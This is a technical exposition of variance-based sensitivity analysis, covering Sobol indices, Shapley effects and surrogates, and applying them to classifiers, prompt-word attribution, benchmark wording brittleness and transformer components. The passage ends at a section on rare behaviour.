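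Estimating a statistic normally takes repeated runs at each setting. *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* (2026) averages K simulations for each set of parameters and calculates the indices from those averages. Some noise remains in the averages, so with ten fresh runs per setting in the three-switch example, a switch with no effect would appear to have a total index of about 0.02.

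Fixed-noise indices measure how much each condition changes the output when the program reuses the same noise. They can vary with the noise value. In the system y = u1 + u2·z, the index of u2 is 0.01 if z = 0.1 and 0.9 if z = 3. In the three-switch system, z only shifts the output, so c1 has an index of 0.8 for every z. The analyst has to repeat the whole analysis for many noise values to find the distribution of these indices.

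Hart, Alexanderian and Gremaud (2016), in *Efficient Computation of Sobol' Indices for Stochastic Models*, argue for fixed-noise indices because averaging the output over the noise first can hide the effect of an input. In their example, y = μ + σ·W, where μ is uniform between 0 and 1, σ is uniform between 1 and 1 + L, and W is standard normal noise. The mean output is μ, so the index of σ for the mean is 0 however widely σ varies. The fixed-noise index of σ, averaged over the noise, is 0.34 for L = 1 and 0.78 for L = 5. An analyst who prefers the simpler approach of averaging first could find the effect of σ by also analysing the variance of y at each setting.

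Fixed-noise indices and total indices that count the noise as an input both require a system that can replay its noise, usually through a random seed. If every run draws fresh noise, the formula for S_j still works, but the formula for T_j gives the joint total index of input j and the noise. In the three-switch example, this would be 0.833 for c1, 0.333 for c2 and 0.167 for a switch with no effect.

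### Noise variables invented by a surrogate

A surrogate of a random system has its own noise variable, which an analyst can control even without control of the original noise. If the analyst uses it to calculate the missing indices, the results may differ from the original system's. Zhu and Sudret (2022), in *Stochastic polynomial chaos expansions to emulate stochastic simulators*, call their surrogate's latent variable "purely artificial". They note that when z is standard normal, μ(c) + σ(c)·z and μ(c) − σ(c)·z have the same distribution for every condition c, so an analyst cannot tell from data on conditions and outputs which form the original system has.

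The choice of form can change an index from 0 to 1. Suppose c is a switch with the values −1 and +1, and z is standard normal noise. The systems y = z and y = c·z both return a standard normal number at either setting of the switch. In y = z, the noise has a first-order index of 1 and the switch has a total index of 0. In y = c·z, both first-order indices are 0 and both total indices are 1, because all the variance comes from the interaction.

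A CVAE or other surrogate trained on pairs of conditions and outputs may learn either version. Its noise index, its total indices with the noise as an input, and its fixed-noise indices therefore cannot be relied on to describe the original system. The first-order indices of the conditions and the indices of the mean or a quantile depend only on the distribution of outputs at each condition, so an accurate surrogate can estimate them.

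### Outputs with many dimensions

Sobol indices apply to a single output number, while a generated image contains thousands. The simplest solution is to compute the indices for a summary such as average brightness, but they then miss everything the summary leaves out. For example, a switch that determines whether a white square appears on the left or the right of a black picture has no effect on the average brightness.

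An aggregated index covers all the output numbers x_1 to x_q together:

aggregated index of c_j = [sum over k of Var(E[x_k | c_j])] / [sum over k of Var(x_k)].

If nothing else in the picture varies, the switch that moves the square has an aggregated index of 1. Output numbers with large variances dominate the index, so measurements in different units need rescaling first.

*A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (Collins, Huerta and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to reduce the work. The analyst expresses each output as an average plus a weighted sum of a few basic patterns, often found by principal component analysis, and calculates indices for the weights. The analyst can examine these indices separately, combine them into one aggregated index, or convert them into an index for every location. *Fast pick-freeze estimation of Sobol' sensitivity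 maps using basis expansions* uses this approach to map where each input matters.

Methods that compare outputs location by location suit simulations on a fixed grid better than free-form pictures. If a generator places its subject at random, the average of many dog pictures and the average of many cat pictures may both be blurs. The word that specifies the animal would then have a low aggregated index, although it determines what every picture shows. Summarizing each picture with an image classifier's output would capture the difference.

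Variance may also be the wrong measure. *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a comparative case study* (2024) notes that variance-based methods assume that variance is enough to describe the uncertainty of the output, and it treats methods that compare whole distributions as a separate group. One index of this broader kind, the Cramér–von Mises index, replaces y with the yes-or-no question of whether y is at most t:

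index of c_j = [average over t of Var(P(y ≤ t | c_j))] / [average over t of P(y ≤ t)·(1 − P(y ≤ t))],

where P is a probability and t follows the distribution of y. The index is 0 if c_j does not affect the distribution of y and 1 if c_j determines y. If a switch changes the standard deviation of normally distributed noise from 1 to 3 without changing its mean, its first-order Sobol index is 0 and its Cramér–von Mises index is about 0.04. The rank-based method in *Global Sensitivity Analysis* estimates both kinds of index from the same runs.

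### Correlated inputs and Shapley effects

The variances in the Sobol decomposition add up to the variance of the output only if the inputs are independent, and in real prompts they often are not. People who write "snow" are more likely to write "winter" too, so part of the variance associated with one word is also associated with the other.

For example, let y = u1 + u2, where both inputs are standard normal and have a correlation of 0.8. Each input has a first-order index of 0.9, because knowing one largely reveals the other, so the two indices add up to 1.8. Each has a total index of only 0.1, because little variance remains in one input once the other is known. An input's total index can therefore be smaller than its first-order index, which is impossible with independent inputs.

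Shapley effects are a common alternative. They use a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit among players. The analyst imagines learning the inputs one at a time. An input's effect is the increase in Var(E[y | known inputs]) when that input becomes known, averaged over all possible orders. Dividing the effects by Var(y) gives shares that are never negative and add up to 1.

If the inputs are independent, each input's Shapley effect is its first-order index plus an equal share of every interaction that involves it, as *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) explains. In the three-switch example, the shares are 0.667 for c1, 0.083 for each of c2 and c3, and 0.167 for z. With correlated inputs, the shares still add up to 1, but they are harder to interpret. The table compares the indices for two systems whose inputs have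 a correlation of 0.8:

| System | Input | First-order index | Total index | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = u1 + u2 | u1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| y = u1 + u2 | u2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| y = u1 | u1 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| y = u1 | u2 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.32 |

In the system y = u1, the output does not depend on u2, yet u2 receives almost a third of the variance because it carries information about u1. This share is a reasonable measure of how useful u2 is for predicting y, but it is misleading about what would happen if someone changed u2 alone. A Shapley effect also mixes an input's own effect with its interactions and correlations. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* adds that nobody can verify how much each part contributes, since correlated inputs have no unique variance decomposition.

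Calculating Shapley effects also takes a lot of computation. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) points out that their definition involves every possible subset of inputs, and *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) investigates using surrogates to make the calculation practical.

Saha, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks*, use knowledge of cause and effect instead. They trace each input of a neural network back to its own independent source of randomness and divide the variance among those sources. For the system y = u1, if u2 influences u1, their ordering-based version gives u2 a share of 0.64 and u1 a share of 0.36, because u1 passes on variation that started in u2. If u1 influences u2, all of the variance is assigned to u1. The method needs a correct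 causal diagram of the inputs with no hidden common causes, which is often unavailable.

An analyst who sets a generator's conditions can avoid the problem by drawing them independently. The ordinary indices then keep their meaning, but they describe how the generator responds to a mixture of prompts that may include combinations of conditions nobody would write.

### Using a surrogate to save runs

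When model runs take a lot of computation, analysts often calculate the indices from a surrogate. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, for example, uses an emulator fitted to 1,000 runs of a model of material strength.

Polynomial chaos expansions are especially convenient for this purpose. They approximate y by a weighted sum of polynomials,

y ≈ w_0 + w_1·Ψ_1 + w_2·Ψ_2 + …,

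which the analyst chooses to suit the input distributions. Each polynomial Ψ has mean 0 and variance 1, and the product of two different ones averages to zero. The analyst can therefore read the indices from the weights. To find the index of a group of inputs, the analyst adds the squared weights of all polynomials that contain exactly those inputs and divides by the sum of all squared weights except w_0². The three-switch formula is itself such an expansion. Its polynomials are c1, c2·c3 and z, with weights of 2, 1 and 1, so the indices are 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6.

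For a random system, the surrogate must reproduce a whole distribution at each setting of the inputs. The generalized lambda model does this with a flexible bell-like distribution whose four parameters vary with the inputs, and one run at each setting is enough to fit it. Zhu and Sudret warn that this model cannot represent a distribution with several peaks, such as the brightness of pictures that are either very dark or very bright, but their newer surrogate can.

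Panin proved how far a surrogate's indices can be from the true ones. Let e be the surrogate's root-mean-square error divided by the standard deviation of y. If S is the true index of any group of inputs and Ŝ is the surrogate's, then

|S − Ŝ| ≤ [√(S·(1 − Ŝ)) + √(Ŝ·(1 − S))]·e ≤ e.

The same bound holds for total indices. If e is 0.1, every index is within 0.1 of its true value, and an input with no effect has an estimated total index of at most e² = 0.01. An input with a larger estimate must therefore have some effect.

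A surrogate with a high R² can still give Sobol indices with large errors. Because e² = 1 − R², a surrogate needs an R² of 0.99 to guarantee indices within 0.1 of their true values. With an R² of 0.9, the error can be as large as 0.32, so two surrogates with that score could give indices for the same input that differ by up to 0.6, such as 0.2 and 0.8 when the true value is 0.5. Saves and colleagues likewise warn that equally accurate emulators can rely on different inputs. Still, prediction error limits the error in Sobol indices, but not in derivatives.

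The first bound can be exact, as it is for the surrogate that predicts 2·c1 for the averages of the three-switch system. The surrogate's prediction error is 1 and the standard deviation of the averages is √5, so e is 1/√5 ≈ 0.447. The surrogate gives c1 an index of 1 instead of 0.8, which is an error of 0.2. The bound is the same, [0 + √(1·0.2)]·0.447 = 0.2.

Analysts have to estimate e from new runs, with inputs drawn from the same distribution used to compute the indices. If the outputs are noisy and the indices describe the mean output, analysts also have to remove the noise from the measured error, as in the earlier section on repeated runs.

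Some surrogates have predictable biases. Hart and colleagues used multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), which build a function from straight-line pieces. MARS tends to leave out weak inputs, so it underestimates their indices and overestimates those of strong inputs. They consider this an advantage when the aim is to separate important inputs from unimportant ones. On a test function with 15 inputs, they fitted surrogates to between 100 and 1,000 runs and repeated each experiment 500 times. The average error in the indices fell roughly in proportion to n^−0.65 for MARS and n^−0.51 for polynomial chaos, where n is the number of runs. But their version of MARS only adds up the separate effects of the inputs, so it would miss the interaction between c2 and c3 however many runs they used.

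Estimating a surrogate's sensitivity indices by random sampling adds sampling error to the surrogate's own error. *Estimation and model errors in Gaussian-process-based Sensitivity Analysis of functional outputs* (2025) treats the two separately. Drawing more samples from the surrogate reduces only the sampling error. Bayesian surrogates, which Collins and colleagues review, give a probability distribution for each index that reflects the limited number of training runs. This helps only if the surrogate can represent the system, because a surrogate that excludes interactions could give a narrow interval around the wrong value.

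### Sobol indices for image classifiers

Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, used Sobol indices to find the parts of a picture that affect a classifier's decision. They divided each picture into an 11 by 11 grid and faded each region towards a uniform colour by a random amount between 0 and 1. These 121 numbers were the inputs, and the classifier's score for the class being explained was y. With N = 32, computing a map of total indices with Jansen's formulas took 32 × 123 = 3,936 runs per picture.

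To test the maps, they removed pixels in order of importance and recorded how quickly the classifier's score fell. Lower results are better. The table shows three of the four networks:

| Method | Access to the network's internals | ResNet50V2 | VGG16 | EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total Sobol index | No | 0.121 | 0.109 | 0.104 |
| RISE, another random-masking method | No | 0.127 | 0.121 | 0.119 |
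| Hiding one region at a time | No | 0.350 | 0.357 | 0.252 |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | 0.123 | 0.095 | 0.091 |

The Sobol maps did better than the other methods that need only the classifier's outputs, and they took about half as long as RISE. Integrated gradients, which uses the network's derivatives, did better than the Sobol maps on every network except ResNet50V2.

A total index cannot show whether a region raises or lowers the score for a class. Fel and colleagues therefore tried a signed version, which hides one region at a time and makes its index negative if hiding it raises the score. This version located the right object better than the unsigned one in some tests on pictures with several objects, but did worse in the pixel-removal test.

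Their experiment with film reviews shows how much the input distribution matters. The random masks removed half of the words on average, and the resulting importance scores were worse than those from removing one word at a time. For the language model BERT, the signed Sobol version scored 0.598 and single-word removal scored 0.531, where lower is again better. The Sobol result improved to 0.527 when the masks removed far fewer words. The model's output may depend on different words when half of the review is missing than when the review is complete.

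In *Sensitivity Analysis of Image Classification Models Using Generalized Polynomial Chaos*, Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025) asked which changes in a factory camera's view affect a classifier. In one experiment, a network with 11.7 million parameters sorted images of welds into six classes. They made 1,000 variants of one image by scaling its brightness by a factor between 0 and 2, rotating it by up to 30 degrees and tilting it by up to 20 degrees. They then fitted a polynomial chaos expansion of order 4, which has 35 weights for three inputs, to the network's outputs.

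A second experiment tested a classifier that checks the emblems on BMW cars. The researchers took 100 real photographs while adjusting a lamp between 0 and 7,000 lux and turning the emblem through all angles. In both experiments, y was the log-odds of a class, log(p/(1 − p)), because a polynomial fitted to the probability p itself could give values below 0 or above 1.

| Source of variance | Weld classifier | Emblem classifier |
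|---|---|---|
| Brightness alone | 0.171 | 0.229 |
| Rotation alone | 0.110 | 0.368 |
| Tilt alone | 0.370 | not varied |
| Brightness with rotation | 0.030 | 0.403 |
| Brightness with tilt | 0.162 | not varied |
| Rotation with tilt | 0.096 | not varied |
| All three together | 0.061 | not varied |
| Relative error of the surrogate | 0.057 | 0.23 |

For the weld image, tilt had the largest effect, with a total index of 0.370 + 0.162 + 0.096 + 0.061 = 0.689. Interactions accounted for 35 percent of the variance, which changing one property at a time would have missed. The ranking also depends on the chosen ranges, and it might be very different for a camera that never tilts by more than 2 degrees.

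The surrogate for the emblem classifier is too inaccurate to establish Bahr and colleagues' conclusion that the interaction of brightness and rotation matters most. If its relative error is the quantity e in Panin's bound, each index could be wrong by up to 0.23, but the interaction exceeds the effect of rotation alone by only 0.035. The weld indices are more precise, but they describe the classifier's response to variants of one image, and the researchers leave open whether they would hold for other images.

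## Which prompt words and settings drive text and image generators

The bridge and solar-cell models in earlier sections had a fixed list of numerical inputs. A prompt has no such list, so the analyst has to decide what counts as an input. One option is a variable for each word, which is 1 if the word stays in the prompt and 0 if the analyst deletes it. Other possible inputs are the phrasing of a request, its language, or a setting such as the temperature. The random seed determines z. The summary output y can be a score, such as whether an answer is correct, or the distance between a new output and the output for the original prompt.

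### How SMILE scores the words of a prompt

*Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, a master's thesis from the University of Hull, adapts LIME to generators. To explain one prompt, the program takes these steps:

1. It makes altered prompts by deleting different sets of words. "Transform the weather to make it snowing" becomes "to make snowing" or "Transform the to it".
2. It runs the generator on the original prompt and on each altered prompt. An image editor receives the same starting picture every time.
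3. It converts the outputs into embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar words or pictures close together.
4. It measures the Wasserstein distance Δ_j between the output for altered prompt j and the original output.
5. It gives each altered prompt a weight that is higher the closer the prompt is to the original.
6. It fits a weighted linear model that predicts Δ_j from the words that remain.

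The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one collection of weighted points into another, where work is the weight moved times the distance it travels. For two texts, the points are the embeddings of their words. To turn "snowy road" into "icy road", half of the weight stays on "road" and the other half moves from "snowy" to "icy". If those two words are 0.4 apart, the distance between the texts is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

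The weight of altered prompt j is

w_j = exp(−(δ_j/σ)²),

where δ_j is its Wasserstein distance from the original prompt and σ sets how fast the weight falls. With c_ij = 1 if prompt j keeps word i and 0 otherwise, the surrogate is

Δ_j ≈ θ_0 + sum over words i of θ_i·c_ij.

When an important word stays in the prompt, the output stays close to the original, so the word's coefficient θ_i is strongly negative. The program colours each word by its influence. The colours show how much a word changes the output but not what it changes, because distance measures only the size of the change.

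Before fitting, the program resamples the embeddings to test whether each Δ_j could be due to chance, and it discards altered prompts that fail the test. The test accounts for variation between runs only if the embeddings come from several runs of each prompt. Discarding prompts also removes some of the best evidence that a deleted word had no effect.

### How well the word scores hold up

The thesis tested the method on versions of GPT, LLaMA and Claude and on three image editors. In one test, the author marked the words that ought to matter in ten prompts and measured how often a marked word scored higher than an unmarked one. This happened 84 percent of the time for GPT and LLaMA, 88 percent for Claude, and 89 percent for the image editor Instruct-Pix2Pix. Guessing would give 50 percent. These figures measure agreement with a person's expectations, and a generator may rely on other words.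 For another editor, Diffusers-Inpaint, the figure was 44 percent, and the thesis attributes the low fidelity to the editor's poor performance.

Fidelity is more informative. The table gives the weighted R² of the linear surrogate, measured on the same altered prompts that the program used to fit it:

| Generator | 32 altered prompts | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
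| LLaMA | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Claude | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Instruct-Pix2Pix | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Img2Img-Turbo | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.60 |

The thesis concludes that more altered prompts generally improve fidelity for GPT and LLaMA, because the surrogate's squared error falls. For GPT, the error fell from 0.039 to 0.012, but the implied variance of the distances fell even faster, from about 0.13 to 0.02, so the surrogate explained a smaller share of that variance.

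The language models' prompt was "What is the meaning of life?" Its six words allow only 64 combinations, so a sample of 256 must contain repeats. Running each combination four times would have shown how much of the unexplained variance came from random variation and how much from interactions between words.

The thesis also added three symbols to the end of each prompt, asterisks for the language models and hash signs for the image editors, and compared the explanations before and after. On a scale where 1 means complete overlap, the language models scored between 0.44 and 0.62 and the image editors scored 0.85. The low scores may come from the language models rather than the explanation method, since language models can react strongly to meaningless characters.

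### What a linear surrogate misses

Suppose that an image generator receives the prompt "a snowy street in winter", and that either "snowy" or "winter" is enough to produce snow. Let y be 1 if the picture has no snow and 0 if it does. If all four combinations of the two words are equally likely and have equal weight, the best linear surrogate is 0.75 − 0.5·(snowy) − 0.5·(winter):

| Words kept | y | Linear prediction |
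|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | −0.25 |
| "snowy" only | 0 | 0.25 |
| "winter" only | 0 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 1 | 0.75 |

The surrogate has an R² of 2/3 and is off by 0.25 in every row. A tree that tests for "snowy" and then, if it is absent, for "winter" is exact. It predicts 0 if the prompt contains either word and 1 if it contains neither.

Weighting makes the problem worse. Prompts missing one word count for more than prompts missing both because they are closer to the original, but deleting either word alone has no effect. As the weight of the last row, where both words are missing, approaches zero, so do both coefficients, and the picture of the street then seems to depend on neither word.

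The R² of 2/3 is also the sum of the two words' first-order indices. This equality holds whenever the analyst keeps or deletes each word independently and weights all runs equally, so a linear surrogate cannot capture interactions. The thesis tries only linear surrogates and leaves trees to future work. A tree would need enough runs in every leaf, and a greedy algorithm could still miss a pair of words that matter only in combination, like c2 and c3 in the three-switch example.

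### How much a test score depends on wording

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the variation in a language model's test results comes from wording that should make no difference. They added typos, stray spaces, quotation marks, personas and emotional phrases to questions from published tests, and had a language model paraphrase the questions. To check that the answers stayed the same, they had a language model review 2,400 examples of the riskiest changes, and it found five failures. For instance, splitting the phrase "greater than" could change the logic of a question.

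Here y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let m(q) be the average of y for question q over all wordings and runs, and m(q, p) its average over runs for wording p of that question. Applying the law of total variance twice gives

Var(y) = Var(m(q)) + average over q of Var(m(q, p) | q) + average of Var(y | q, p).

The three terms measure the difficulty of the questions, the effect of wording, and run-to-run randomness. The researchers ran each wording only once, so they could not separate the effect of wording from randomness. Their brittleness score is the sum of the last two terms divided by Var(y), so it is an upper limit on the share of variance due to wording. In the terms of the previous section, it is the joint total index of wording and noise.

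The brittleness score also depends on which questions are in the test. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in every wording and another in half of its wordings. The variance is 0.1875, of which 0.125 comes from wording, so brittleness is 2/3. Adding a third question that the model always gets wrong reduces brittleness to 1/3, although the model is just as sensitive to wording.

Brittleness was roughly 50 percent for most open-weight models and over 25 percent for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On two of the tests, MMLU and GPQA, wording and noise accounted for more than half of the variance across models. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models are now similarly competent on these tests and differ mainly in their sensitivity to wording.

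Average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests shows which changes did the damage:

| Model | Original | Typos | Extra spaces | Quotation marks | Free paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 74.4% | 72.2% | 76.8% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 64.7% | 69.5% | 73.2% | 69.4% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5% | 74.0% | 80.1% | 76.9% | 81.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 58.9% | 60.9% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
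| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 34.2% | 34.1% | 21.9% | 46.7% |

Adding five quotation marks to each end of the question halved the accuracy of the smallest Llama model, while completely rewording the question slightly raised it. The typos were heavy, with each word having a 50 percent chance of being altered, and milder typos would presumably have produced lower brittleness scores. A single wording change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63 percent of cases.

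Changes to a prompt also interact. Applying two in sequence to MMLU questions reduced Qwen 3 8B's accuracy by up to about 45 percent, far more than either change alone. The result also depended on which change came first. A linear or tree surrogate cannot represent this effect of order if its inputs record only which changes are present.

### Language, phrasing and answer format in a political test

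A variance analysis can also attribute the variation to specific settings. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) did this for the Political Compass Test in *Navigating the digital spectrum*. The test has 62 statements, each with four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It places the respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, both running from −10 to 10.

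The study covered eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. For each model, numerical precision and political persona, it used 300 combinations of settings drawn by Latin hypercube sampling. The settings included 14 languages, five phrasings of the instruction, four kinds of answer label, the order of the options and the wording of the persona. The study calculated the randomness of the answers directly from the probability that the model gave to each option, without sampling answers over repeated runs.

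The law of total variance again separates the randomness of the answers at fixed settings from the effect of the settings. With C for a coordinate and s for a combination of settings, the researchers divide the second part further:

Var(E[C | s]) ≈ sum over settings k of σ_k² + σ_res².

Each σ_k² is the variance due to one setting, and σ_res² is the leftover variance, which includes interactions between settings. For each persona, 300 samples from 134,400 possible combinations are too few to identify every interaction.

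Language was one of the strongest influences and often shifted a coordinate by about 0.5 to 0.8 points. Phrasing, answer labels and option order also had clear effects, while numerical precision mattered least for the larger models. Personas had much larger effects. Gemma 3 12B scored −2.73 on the economic axis without a persona, 6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire and −7.42 as a Marxist. Changing the language usually did not change the order of the personas, so Debevc and colleagues interpret the shifts as measurement drift rather than separate political views for each language.

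The answer format alone can make a model appear to hold a political position. A model that always picks the first option listed would score 0.0 on the economic axis and 4.36 on the social axis, which looks clearly authoritarian. The researchers removed this artefact by averaging over four arrangements of the options and labels. The smallest model then stayed near the centre under every persona, and its individual answers pointed in the expected direction only half the time, as random answers would. A decision tree fitted to its coordinates would detect almost no pattern, because the model was not responding to the statements.

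For the four largest models, lowering the temperature made the answers less random but the coordinates more sensitive to the prompt, and total variation stayed roughly constant. Brittlebench ran Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature 0, so the model's brittleness score may not hold at other temperatures.

In the same study, the effect of political personas depended on the choice of y. Personas can move a questionnaire score across most of its range but have a modest effect on another task. When the models classified hate speech, political personas accounted for a standard deviation of at most 0.13 in the average probability of the label "hate", on a scale from 0 to 1.

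### Variation between random seeds

Image generators also vary from run to run, producing different pictures from the same prompt when the seed changes. *Words Worth a Thousand Pictures* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured this variation in Stable Diffusion XL, DALL-E 3 and Imagen. It scored the similarity of pictures from 0 to 1 and used human judgements to set 0.85 as the threshold for high similarity.

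Images generated from the same prompt vary less when the prompt is detailed. DALL-E 3 images for "a matte orange ball in the center against a pure white background" had a similarity of 0.99, compared with 0.68 for "orange ball against white background", where "orange" could also mean the fruit. Across real prompts, length, concreteness and the number of meanings of the words were among the features that most influenced variability.

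The researchers then generated 300 pictures for each of 50 prompts to find how many times someone could reuse a prompt before any two pictures were near-duplicates. It took 10 to 50 seeds for Imagen and 50 to 200 for the other two models. This measure is strict because 50 pictures form 1,225 pairs and only one pair has to be close.

Distances between pictures can also feed a variance analysis. Tang and colleagues prove that the average squared distance between embeddings is proportional to their total variance. The share of variation due to the prompt is therefore

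1 − (average squared distance for the same prompt) / (average squared distance for independently drawn prompts).

If the two averages are 0.3 and 1.2, the prompt accounts for 75 percent of the variation, and the seed, alone or in combination with the prompt, accounts for the rest. SMILE needs the same baseline, because if new seeds alone change an image by 0.3, an equal change after deleting a word is not evidence that the word matters.

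### Variance indices inside a transformer

An analyst with access to a network's internals can treat its parts as inputs. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer has an attention component and an MLP component. Each component computes a vector and adds it to a running total that later layers use. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, disturb one component at a time, either by swapping its vector for the one it computed for another prompt or by deleting the vector, which means replacing it with zeros.

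Here y is the score of the correct next token minus the score of a chosen wrong one. For each component, they calculate

swap index = average of (y − y_swap)² / (2·Var(y)),

deletion index = average of (y − y_zero)² / (2·Var(y)).

This is Jansen's formula for the total index, with the swapped vector in place of a redrawn input. If the swap index is higher than the deletion index, giving later layers wrong information from the component is more harmful than giving them none, which suggests that the component carries content specific to the prompt. If the deletion index is higher, later layers depend more on the component being active than on what it contains.

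In GPT-2 small, the MLP in the first layer had a swap index 2.3 times its deletion index on a test of factual recall. Given the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", the model normally ranks "Yahoo" first. Replacing the MLP's vector with the one from "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved "Yahoo" down to 95th place. The swap index ranked this MLP first of 24 components, while three ordinary importance scores, based on deletion, gradients and direct contribution to the answer, ranked it between ninth and 13th. On another task, working out who receives an object, the swap index and two of those scores all ranked an attention component in a late layer near the top.

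The researchers also varied which prompts they swapped to find what information each component carries. For the first-layer MLP, the swap index was 0.214 when the two prompts had different subjects and relations. It fell to 0.081 when they shared a relation, such as citizenship, but only to 0.172 when they shared a subject. The late attention component showed the opposite pattern, with its index falling from 0.067 to 0.014 when the prompts shared a subject.

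These figures only approximate Sobol indices, because the components' vectors depend on one another. Guo and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error, and this bound grows with the dependence and with the mismatch between a swap and a true redraw. They also treat any index above 1 as a sign that the swap has pushed the network into an unrealistic state, since a true total index cannot exceed 1 when the inputs are independent.

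### Problems with changing text

Deleting a word and replacing it also measure different effects. Deleting "night" from a prompt leaves the time of day unspecified, and the generator may still produce a night scene. A low score after deletion therefore does not mean that specifying the time of day has no effect. Replacing "night" with "noon" tests how the picture changes when the prompt specifies a different time.

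Deleting words also produces unnatural prompts. According to the thesis on SMILE, missing words can break the grammar, change the meaning or lead a language model to invent content. The surrogate then partly describes how the generator responds to broken sentences. In the film-review experiment by Fel and colleagues, importance scores improved when the masks removed fewer words, which is consistent with this problem. Synonyms and paraphrases keep prompts natural, but they mainly test the effect of wording rather than of changing the request itself.

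The choice of distance also affects how well the surrogate fits. For GPT, the linear surrogate's R² was 0.71 with Wasserstein distances for both prompts and outputs, and 0.32 with cosine distances, which compare the directions of embeddings. The thesis uses Wasserstein distances for this reason. But changing the output distance changes y, so a higher R² may only mean that the new y is easier to predict with a straight line. Agreement with human judgments is a better test. When Tang and colleagues asked workers which of two pictures was closer to a third, raw pixel differences matched the majority in 55 to 63 percent of cases and the best embedding distance in 75 to 78 percent. Even a good general distance combines all visible changes, so a score that measures only snow is better for studying how prompts affect snow.

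An analyst can delete words from a prompt independently, but their meanings still depend on their neighbours. "Heavy" means something different before "rain" than before "traffic", and "not" needs a word to negate. Grouping words into phrases, so that "heavy rain" is kept or deleted as a unit, removes some of these interactions.

A template avoids many of these problems. In "a [weather] [place] at [time], in the style of [style]", the analyst can fill each gap independently from a short list, and nearly every combination is a normal prompt. A tree can then test for "snowy" or "night", and the Sobol procedure applies directly. With the seed as a fifth input and N = 500, the procedure requires 500 × 7 = 3,500 pictures. That would take about 17 hours at the 17 seconds per picture that Instruct-Pix2Pix needed in the thesis's LIME runs. The results describe the generator's response to that template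 and those lists, and a longer prompt or an unlisted style could change the ranking.

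## Testing whether the explanation matches the system

A decision tree fitted to a generator's outputs can look convincing but misdescribe the generator. To check the tree, the analyst runs both on the same new inputs and compares their outputs. The result depends heavily on which inputs the analyst chooses, and even close agreement leaves several questions unanswered.

### Three measures of fidelity

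The comparison uses the measures from earlier sections: the agreement rate, which is the share of test inputs on which the two give the same answer; D, the average squared difference between their answers; and

R² = 1 − D / (variance of the system's answers).

For a random system, the answer to compare is the average or most frequent one.

Burger uses the term "target-model fidelity" for the surrogate's agreement with the system on test inputs drawn from a specified distribution. All three measures depend on this distribution, which can differ from the one the analyst used to fit the surrogate.

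Suppose an image generator gives daytime scenes a brightness of 0.7, night scenes with neon signs 0.5, and all other night scenes 0.2. A tree tests only for the word "night" and predicts 0.2 if the word is present and 0.7 if it is not. For the agreement rate, a picture counts as dark if its brightness is below 0.4.

| Test prompts | Agreement rate | D | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% day, 49% plain night, 1% neon night | 99% | 0.0009 | 0.99 |
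| Only the night prompts from that mixture | 98% | 0.0018 | −0.02 |
| Night prompts, half of them with neon | 50% | 0.045 | −1.00 |

The tree is the same in every row. In the second row, its agreement rate is 98 percent but its R² is about zero, because it gives every night prompt the same answer and so predicts no better than a constant.

An overall error is a weighted average of the errors in different regions:

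D = sum over regions of (share of test inputs in the region) × (D within the region).

This explains why the error near the explained cases in Burger's experiment was twice the overall error. Only 4.3 percent of the test points lay in the nearest region, while 78.3 percent lay in the outermost region, where the error was 0.044.

Burger also compares the surrogate with an explicit reference predictor r:

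skill = 1 − D(surrogate) / D(reference).

The skill equals R² if r always predicts the system's average answer on the test inputs. Burger instead used the average answer on the fitting points as the reference. The surrogates' skill averaged 0.74 overall but only 0.26 near the explained cases.

A tree divides the inputs into regions, so the analyst can report fidelity for each leaf. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) defines a leaf's fidelity as the estimated probability that the system gives the leaf's answer. A tree that agrees with the system on 95 percent of inputs can have a leaf that covers 2 percent of inputs and agrees only 60 percent of the time. Someone whose case falls in that leaf needs the 60 percent figure.

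Test inputs must also differ substantially from those used to fit the surrogate. The random forest surrogate in *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* had an R² of at least 0.993 on the runs used to fit it, but a forest of fully grown trees almost always scores well on its own training data. The runs came from 20 Morris passes, in which neighbouring runs differ in only one input. A random split would therefore have put near-copies in both the training and the test data, so the researchers withheld four complete passes at a time. For a text generator, paraphrases of one prompt likewise belong on the same side of the split.

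### Rare behaviour

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* distinguishes agreement on a finite set of points from functional equivalence, in which two models agree on every possible input. The difference matters most for rare behaviour.

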